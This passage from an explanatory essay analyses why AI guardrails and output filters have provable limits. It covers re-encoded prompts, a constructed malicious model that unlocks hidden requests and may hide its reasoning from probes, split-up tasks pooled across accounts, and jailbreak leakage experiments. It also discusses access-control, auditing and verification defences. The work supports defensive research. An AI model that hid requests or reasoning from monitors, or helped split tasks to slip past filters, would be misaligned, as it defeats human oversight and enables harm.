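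The result therefore has little bearing on answers whose danger is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. They conclude that an output filter fails if it has less computing power than the people who will use the answer, which fits the theorem. They also conclude that the only way to judge the harm is ultimately to carry out what the answer proposes. That is true of the measure of harm in the proof, but a chemist can recognise many dangerous instructions without following them.

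This theorem requires only that the reader spend more time on the answer than the filter did. The reader and the model don't have to share a code, which the re-encoding theorem does require.

### Intelligence and judgment

The 2025 paper draws a broad conclusion from these results: safety can't come from filters outside the model, and an aligned system's "intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". The retitled 2026 version puts the point in terms of resources, arguing that safety should receive at least as much computing power as capability and that auditors should have access to a model's internal workings.

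The theorems support part of this by showing that nobody can guarantee the safety of every possible model by adding a much weaker filter. They do not show that a model with built-in judgment would be safe, and the model in the proof is malicious. They compare the running times of a filter and a model, so they don't determine how a company should divide its research budget.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system. It also quotes Gluch, who emphatically rejects the idea that one can align language models from outside without understanding how they work. But according to the notes on Gluch's lecture, the theorem for input filters does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model.

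### Stronger filters

A filter as powerful as the model could solve any puzzle the model can, which removes the basis of the main theorem. Marinov and Fitzgerald give two reasons why this may not settle the matter: one could use such a filter in place of the model, and if the model is hard to align, so is the filter.

Ball and colleagues make the first objection to Scientist AI, whose designers require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. They ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted AI. One answer is that predicting harm and carrying out a task are different jobs. A system built only to make predictions may be easier to trust but still be a poor replacement for an agent that repairs software. Checking a solution can also be easier than finding one, as with a crossword. The second objection is harder to answer, because a filter with enough computing power can still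 make bad judgments. O'Shei makes this kind of objection to Claude's self-assessments, which use a judge as strong as the model.

Using a second model of the same size to make the guard as strong as the model it checks also roughly doubles the computation for each request and adds delay. Sun and colleagues note that a guard can work without visible delay if it finishes while the model is still reading the prompt. Ball and colleagues say companies use small guards because of these same pressures. The largest version of Llama Guard they mention has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

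Running the strong filter only on requests that a weak one flags would save money, but it would not remove this limit. The weak filter cannot tell the harmful prompts in the theorem from innocent ones, so it would send them to the strong filter no more often. A probe that reads the model's internal values is a more promising way to save money because the model has already done the heavy computation. The theorem doesn't cover such a probe, but a malicious model might hide what it has worked out.

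### Worst cases and typical ones

Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the proof constructs a new, malicious model around an honest one, with a special mode that unlocks the hidden request and obeys it. The theorem therefore does not show that anyone can defeat the filter on a particular model in use today. An honestly trained model might fail to unlock the request, or might refuse after reading it.

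Ball and colleagues reply that if a filter's designers can't inspect a model's internals, the filter has to work for every model, so one bad model is enough to rule out a guarantee. They also note that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real attacks. In 2016, for instance, a thief took more than $60 million by using a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that was thought to be only theoretical. Researchers have since found that weaker disguises inspired by the theorem can get past the filters of real systems, so the difference in ability between filter and model matters in practice, though updated filters might still stop some of these disguises.

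The worst cases in this theorem are more worrying than those behind Rice's theorem in that the prompts are quick to produce, whereas an attacker might never find the programs that an otherwise accurate guard misjudges. A low average error rate would therefore offer little protection against the malicious model. For an honest model, this theorem gives no minimum error rate, and only testing can show how often the filter fails.

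### What would remove each limit

These limits and decomposition all leave a guardrail without something it needs, but not the same thing.

| Limit | What the guardrail lacks | Would unlimited computing power help? | What else would remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding with an arbitrary code | The reader's code | No | The code, or the answer before encoding |
| Re-encoding with a short key | The key | Yes, by trying every key on a long text | The key, or the answer before encoding |
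| Input filter weaker than the model | Time to work out what the prompt means | Yes | Reliable access to what the model has worked out |
| Output whose harm takes long to work out | Time to work out the consequences | Yes, if anyone can calculate the harm | Evidence of what happens when someone uses the answer |
| Decomposition with hidden pooling | Knowledge of who holds which answers | No | Proof of which accounts share answers |

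The third row has an exception when the attacker and the model share a random secret as long as the hidden request. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help then, because the prompt alone doesn't determine what the request was.

In both the first and last rows, the requests and outputs can leave out the information that matters. "Rain tomorrow" looks the same whether or not the reader has a code for it, and four requests look the same whether or not one person collects the answers. But the model has to use the code, so the code usually reaches the service in some form, and a guardrail may be able to read it. Pooling happens entirely outside the service, so nothing the service computes from the requests can reveal it.

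More computing power could make a guardrail better at recognising the pieces of a split task, but even the perfect ledgers tested earlier depended on information about whose requests to add together. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts and also controlling how people use the answers. A service that writes programs, for example, could run them on its own computers instead of handing them over, which would let it watch for attempts to put the pieces together.

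## Treating the problem as security

Linking accounts and controlling how people use answers are security measures of the kind Glukhov and colleagues called for in 2023. They argue that controlling model outputs is a computer security problem rather than a machine learning challenge, and that better classifiers alone can't solve it. They point out that computer security often deals with unsolvable problems and still reduces the risk, for example by controlling access and monitoring users.

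The 2024 version is more cautious. Glukhov and colleagues still call current methods fundamentally flawed, but they add that it is unclear whether people who work on AI safety want guarantees. The field may settle for evidence from tests instead.

### Threat models and limits on access

An engineer who treats filtering as classification collects examples, trains a classifier on them and measures its accuracy. That accuracy holds for requests that resemble the examples, but attackers can choose their requests after seeing how the classifier responds. Suppose the crossword chatbot's guardrail caught 99% of last month's attempts to get the prize phrase. If a reader posts a wording that got through, next month's figure could be far lower, even though nobody has changed the guardrail.

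A security engineer starts with a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the chatbot, the attacker might be a reader who wants the phrase, knows how the guardrail works, and has ten accounts and 100 questions. A guarantee against this reader covers every strategy they could use, including untried ones, but doesn't cover someone with eleven accounts. Glukhov and colleagues recommend following *Kerckhoffs's principle*, that a defence should still work when the attacker knows its design.

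Security engineers also limit what people and programs can access. The 2024 paper adapts two access-control models from the 1970s, Bell–LaPadula and Biba, to AI systems with tools. The designer divides users, data and tools into trusted and untrusted groups. If a model that reads strangers' emails can't access the payment system, nobody has to check every email for instructions to send money. The designer needs a guardrail only where information passes from the untrusted group to the trusted one.

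This protects tools and files, but it can't take back what a user has already learned. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that split-up requests would remain hard to stop.

### Pre-approved outputs

The strictest proposal in both versions is to release only outputs that the developers have approved in advance. Each approved output is a *prompt template*, a fixed text with slots for details such as names and dates. The crossword chatbot might have the template "The answer to clue [number] has [number] letters". Developers could find useful templates by grouping past conversations, then check each template by hand. When a request arrives, a classifier picks the template that fits it best, and ordinary software fills the slots with permitted values.

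Templates also stop most encoded answers, because an encoded text would have to match an approved template by chance. In an email assistant, they can keep any instructions an attacker has hidden in an email from reaching the model that decides what to do. One model reads the email and reduces it to "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]", and a second model acts on that sentence without seeing the rest.

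The drawback is that users get only what the developers foresaw. A user who asks why an answer fits the clue gets no explanation unless a template for one exists. If the service also restricts requests to templates, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, a lookup table can replace the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that such a table would be far less useful than today's models.

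Approved outputs can be harmful in combination. With 1,000 fixed outputs there are about 41 billion sets of four, and according to the 2024 paper, checking every combination is infeasible. The choice between outputs also conveys information. With only two permitted outputs, each answer can convey one bit, so a long enough series of answers could in principle convey any text if users can choose what they ask.

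### Measuring what a requester learns

A follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), measures what the requester has learned instead of dividing outputs into permitted and forbidden. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. An *inferential adversary* tries to work out the answer to a forbidden question from outputs that may all be permitted, as in decomposition, and can partly succeed.

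Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer at the start, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability after the conversation. The *impermissible information leakage* is

$$\mathrm{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \,\ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm alone would give the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. But the first rise leaves the adversary nearly sure of the answer, while the second leaves them with almost no idea. Multiplying by $p_{\text{after}}$ gives a leakage of 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

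The researchers used this measure to compare split-up questions with a jailbreak method. Two small models played the adversary and questioned a larger model protected by Llama Guard. The forbidden questions came from a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers kept only those that Llama Guard flagged when they were asked directly.

| Adversary and subject | Leakage, split-up questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, split-up questions | Flags per attack, jailbreak |
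|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Splitting leaked more in every row, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also set off fewer alarms. Choosing the right option in a test is much easier than building anything dangerous, so the figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging the risk of real harm.

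### A limit on leakage

For a guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues require the expected leakage to stay below a limit $\varepsilon$, whichever questions the adversary asks and whichever starting beliefs it has from a specified set. Expected leakage is the average over the answers that the service might give. If the limit holds for each answer separately, then over $k$ answers

$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

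where $D_j$ measures how strongly answer $j$ depends on the earlier answers, given the answer to the forbidden question. The guardrail in this theorem ignores the history, because each request may come from a new session.

The second term matters for split-up tasks. Suppose a prize is in the red box if two coins show the same side and in the blue box if they differ. The chatbot won't name the box but will describe either coin. Knowing one coin leaves the chances at 50:50, so neither answer leaks anything by itself and $k\varepsilon$ can be zero. Knowing both coins reveals the box, a leakage of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ that $D_2$ has to account for entirely.

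The paper shows that the second term disappears if the answers are independent or fully determined once the forbidden answer is known. That could hold when all of the model's outputs follow from a single true answer. It does not hold for the coins, since someone who knows the box still doesn't know what either coin shows.

The operator can cover this case by assuming that some requesters already know the result of one coin. A single answer then leaks 0.69, so the limit on single answers applies. But the guardrail must then be strict with everyone who asks about either coin, including people who know nothing about the other.

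### The price of the limit

The paper's own defence is random refusal. The service gives its normal answer with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{largest expected leakage from one answer}},\ 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns a safe text, such as an empty one. For the coins, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives $t \approx 0.014$, so the service answers about 1 request in 70. Honest users also get 1.4% of the value they would otherwise have had, because the mechanism treats them in the same way.

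Repeated requests weaken the guarantee. After 69 attempts, a requester who knows one coin has a 63% chance of having learned the other, and $k\varepsilon$ has reached 0.69, the full amount there was to learn. To keep $k\varepsilon$ below 0.1 over 1,000 requests, the service could answer only about 1 request in 7,000.

A better mechanism might cost less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for all of them. If $U$ is the information an honest user gains from an answer, then

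$$U \le \varepsilon + \min\bigl[\,\mathcal{H}(\text{honest question} \mid \text{forbidden question}) + I_{\text{permitted}}\,\bigr]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer to the honest question once someone knows the answer to the forbidden one. $I_{\text{permitted}}$ is how much the reply strengthens the adversary's belief in permitted conclusions, and the minimum is over all forbidden questions and adversaries. For a question about bread dough, $\mathcal{H}$ is large and the limit hardly matters. For a vaccine researcher who needs almost the same fact as an attacker, $\mathcal{H}$ is close to zero, so the researcher can learn little more than $\varepsilon$ unless $I_{\text{permitted}}$ is large.

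Random refusal with a single $t$ would also block most answers on harmless subjects such as bread dough. A service could restrict it to dangerous subjects, but would then need a classifier to recognise them. The service also needs a list of forbidden questions and a list of what adversaries may already know. The guarantee depends on both lists, much as a risk budget's guarantee depends on the risk it assigns to each request.

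### Undecidable access rights

Undecidability has not prevented useful security in operating systems. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. Each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own", and commands change the table. For example, Sam creates two files and gives Joe the right to run one and read the other.

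The designer wants to know whether any series of commands could give a right to someone who shouldn't have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system of commands and every starting table.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman noted that, despite their proof, a designer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper, one of them in a proof about how hard it is to decide whether these simple systems are safe. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, says that in the same year as the Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman paper, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety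 an algorithm can check in time proportional to the system's size.

Harrison and colleagues compare this with programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it allows some text to have two readings, but language designers choose grammars they can prove are unambiguous. A company can likewise give its AI agents a permission system simple enough to check. The company has less control over a chatbot's answers, because users decide what to ask.

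### The Chinese Wall

An access matrix lists the rights people have now, which may not be enough. One command in the 1976 paper gives a program the right to read a file and then removes that right. The matrix is the same before and after, but the program has read the file.

In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, described a rule that takes past access into account. Financial firms used it to stop an analyst who had seen one client's secrets from advising a competitor. The firm groups competing companies into classes, and an analyst may open the files of at most one company in each class. If $x$ is the class of a file and $y$ its company, the analyst may open file $t$ only when every file $r$ that they have already opened satisfies

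$$y_r = y_t \quad\text{or}\quad x_r \neq x_t$$

A new analyst can start with any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still open a bank's, but not Oil Company B's.

This resembles a capability ledger, though the ledger is more permissive because it withholds only the answer that would complete a task. Brewer and Nash also identify several difficulties that a ledger shares:

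- **Who the rule applies to.** The history must belong to the person. If it belonged to a person using a particular program, the analyst could open Oil Company B's files with another program. A ledger for each session has the same weakness.
- **Indirect sharing.** One analyst can copy secrets from Oil Company A into the bank's files, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B can read them. The policy therefore also restricts where analysts may write.
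- **Staff.** A firm that serves five competing car companies needs at least five analysts. If all five have also worked for Oil Company A, nobody is left who may open the files of Oil Company B.

The firm has an advantage over a chatbot service because it knows who its analysts are and because UK Stock Exchange rules with the force of law supported the policy. But the computer tracks only the files opened on it, so the policy can't detect two analysts exchanging secrets over lunch, just as a chatbot service can't detect pooling.

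### Refusals that reveal the answer

In databases that answer questions about confidential records, an *auditor* program checks whether a new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal someone's data, and refuses to answer if it would. The refusal itself can reveal the data, as Shmatikov explains in *Query Auditing*, a university lecture based on the paper *Simulatable Auditing* by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005).

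Suppose a database holds three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. Answering would have revealed a number only if the largest was 5, because then all three must be 5. If the largest was 10, for example, the user wouldn't know which of the three it was. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that every number is 5.

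Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim propose that the auditor decide without using the secret data. It looks only at the new question and the earlier questions and answers, and refuses if answering could reveal a number under some possible set of data. In the example, it would refuse to name the largest number whatever the three numbers were. The user could have predicted this refusal, so they learn nothing from it. The drawback is that the auditor sometimes refuses when an answer would have been harmless.

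The same leak can occur in a chatbot. Suppose the crossword chatbot answers "no" to wrong guesses at the prize phrase but refuses to respond to the right one. The refusal confirms the guess, so the chatbot should refuse all guesses. A guardrail that screens requests can do this more easily than one that screens answers. But a capability ledger that refuses D still reveals that D completes a task on its list, even if it never checks the answer.

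Refusals also matter for the leakage guarantee, which assumes that the safe text reveals nothing. Random refusal satisfies this assumption because the chance of a refusal doesn't depend on the answer, but an ordinary output filter violates it because it blocks answers based on their content.

### The case for classifiers

Defenders of classifiers can reply that most protection on the internet works without guarantees. Cohen showed in 1984 that perfect virus detection is impossible, but companies have sold useful virus detectors ever since. Spam filters keep email usable even though they miss some spam.

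An imperfect filter can still succeed if it makes misuse unprofitable. Suppose sending a million spam messages costs $100 and earns $1,000 if all of them arrive. A filter that stops 95% reduces the earnings to $50, so the sender loses money. Glukhov and colleagues also grant that machine learning can make defences harder to get around.

Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers partly support this, because testers rarely found serious weaknesses and the final system flagged very few real queries. Guarantees lead to far more refusals for honest users. Random refusal withheld more than 98% of answers in the coin example, and even a perfect ledger for all traffic led to refusals for many ordinary users. A company that insisted on such guarantees would lose most of its customers on the affected subjects, perhaps to a competitor with no safeguards.

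Each spam message does little harm, so a filter that stops 95% of spam prevents about 95% of the harm. A filter with the same success rate gives much less protection against a person who needs only one success, values it highly and can keep trying. It also gives little protection against split-up tasks.

### Verified access

AI companies already combine classifiers with limits on access, most visibly in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocking classifiers. An earlier programme, Project Glasswing, gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software.

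Verification changes the probability that a request leads to harm, even when the text stays the same. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unknown people who ask how to exploit a flaw would do harm with the answer, compared with 1 in 100,000 verified professionals. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the guardrail refuses the first group and answers the second. It applies the same cutoff to both groups, but proof of identity gives it a better estimate of the risk.

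LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program as giving specialists models without filters in return for closer monitoring. Anthropic describes the classifiers as only reduced, so some blocking probably remains.

Governments can restrict access too. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the US administration. Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and it then received permission to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI objected to making such approval the long-term default. Restricting access stops a split-up task if the requester can't get an account, but it also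 excludes nearly every honest user, so companies and governments can hardly do it for more than a few models or a short time.

### Bans, rate limits and controls on actions

Account bans make a classifier more effective against people who keep trying. Suppose each openly malicious attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then

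$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.20} \approx 4.8\%$$

An attacker would need about 21 accounts on average, which would cost $420 at $20 each. Without bans, the attacker could keep trying from one account until an attempt worked. An attacker who splits up the task avoids most of this cost, because ordinary-looking requests seldom lead to a ban.

Rate limits restrict how many requests an account can make in a given period. They keep $k$ small in the leakage formula, so the service can allow a larger $\varepsilon$ for the same total and refuse fewer honest users. But a person with ten accounts has ten times the limit, and a task split into only four pieces may fit within any limit that ordinary users would accept.

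Controls on an AI agent's actions can sometimes use facts where a classifier would have to guess. Suppose a company hires a tester to look for weaknesses in its network, and the tester uses an AI agent. A classifier that reads the tester's request can only estimate whether the tester has permission. But if the company gives the AI service a list of the network addresses covered by the contract, a monitor can block connections to all other addresses. Amer and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce such a rule exactly if it can check every action in time to block it.

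### Security or classification

Security and classification are mostly complementary methods. Glukhov and colleagues need a classifier to pick the right template, and a ledger needs one to recognise which piece an answer supplies. How well a classifier performs also depends on who can reach it, how often they can try and what happens after an alarm, so an error rate measured without these conditions is a poor measure of how well the service is protected.

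The security framing improves how people test and describe a safeguard. It encourages reports such as "A tester with ten accounts, a month of time and knowledge of the design failed to complete any of these tasks." Readers can then judge whether real attackers have more accounts, time or knowledge. Such a result is evidence from a test, not a guarantee, but it is more useful for assessing a safeguard against people who adapt than a test-set result such as "The classifier catches 95% of harmful requests."

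Operators have to choose how much certainty to demand, and they should demand more when the potential harm is greater. For spam or minor fraud, a low average error rate is usually enough, and the drawbacks of strict guarantees would outweigh the benefits. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, it can be right to restrict a whole subject to verified users, although some students and independent researchers will lose access.

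Neither approach solves hidden pooling. A Chinese Wall works only if the firm knows which analyst opened each file, and an auditor has to know which earlier answers a user may already have. A chatbot service often lacks this information.
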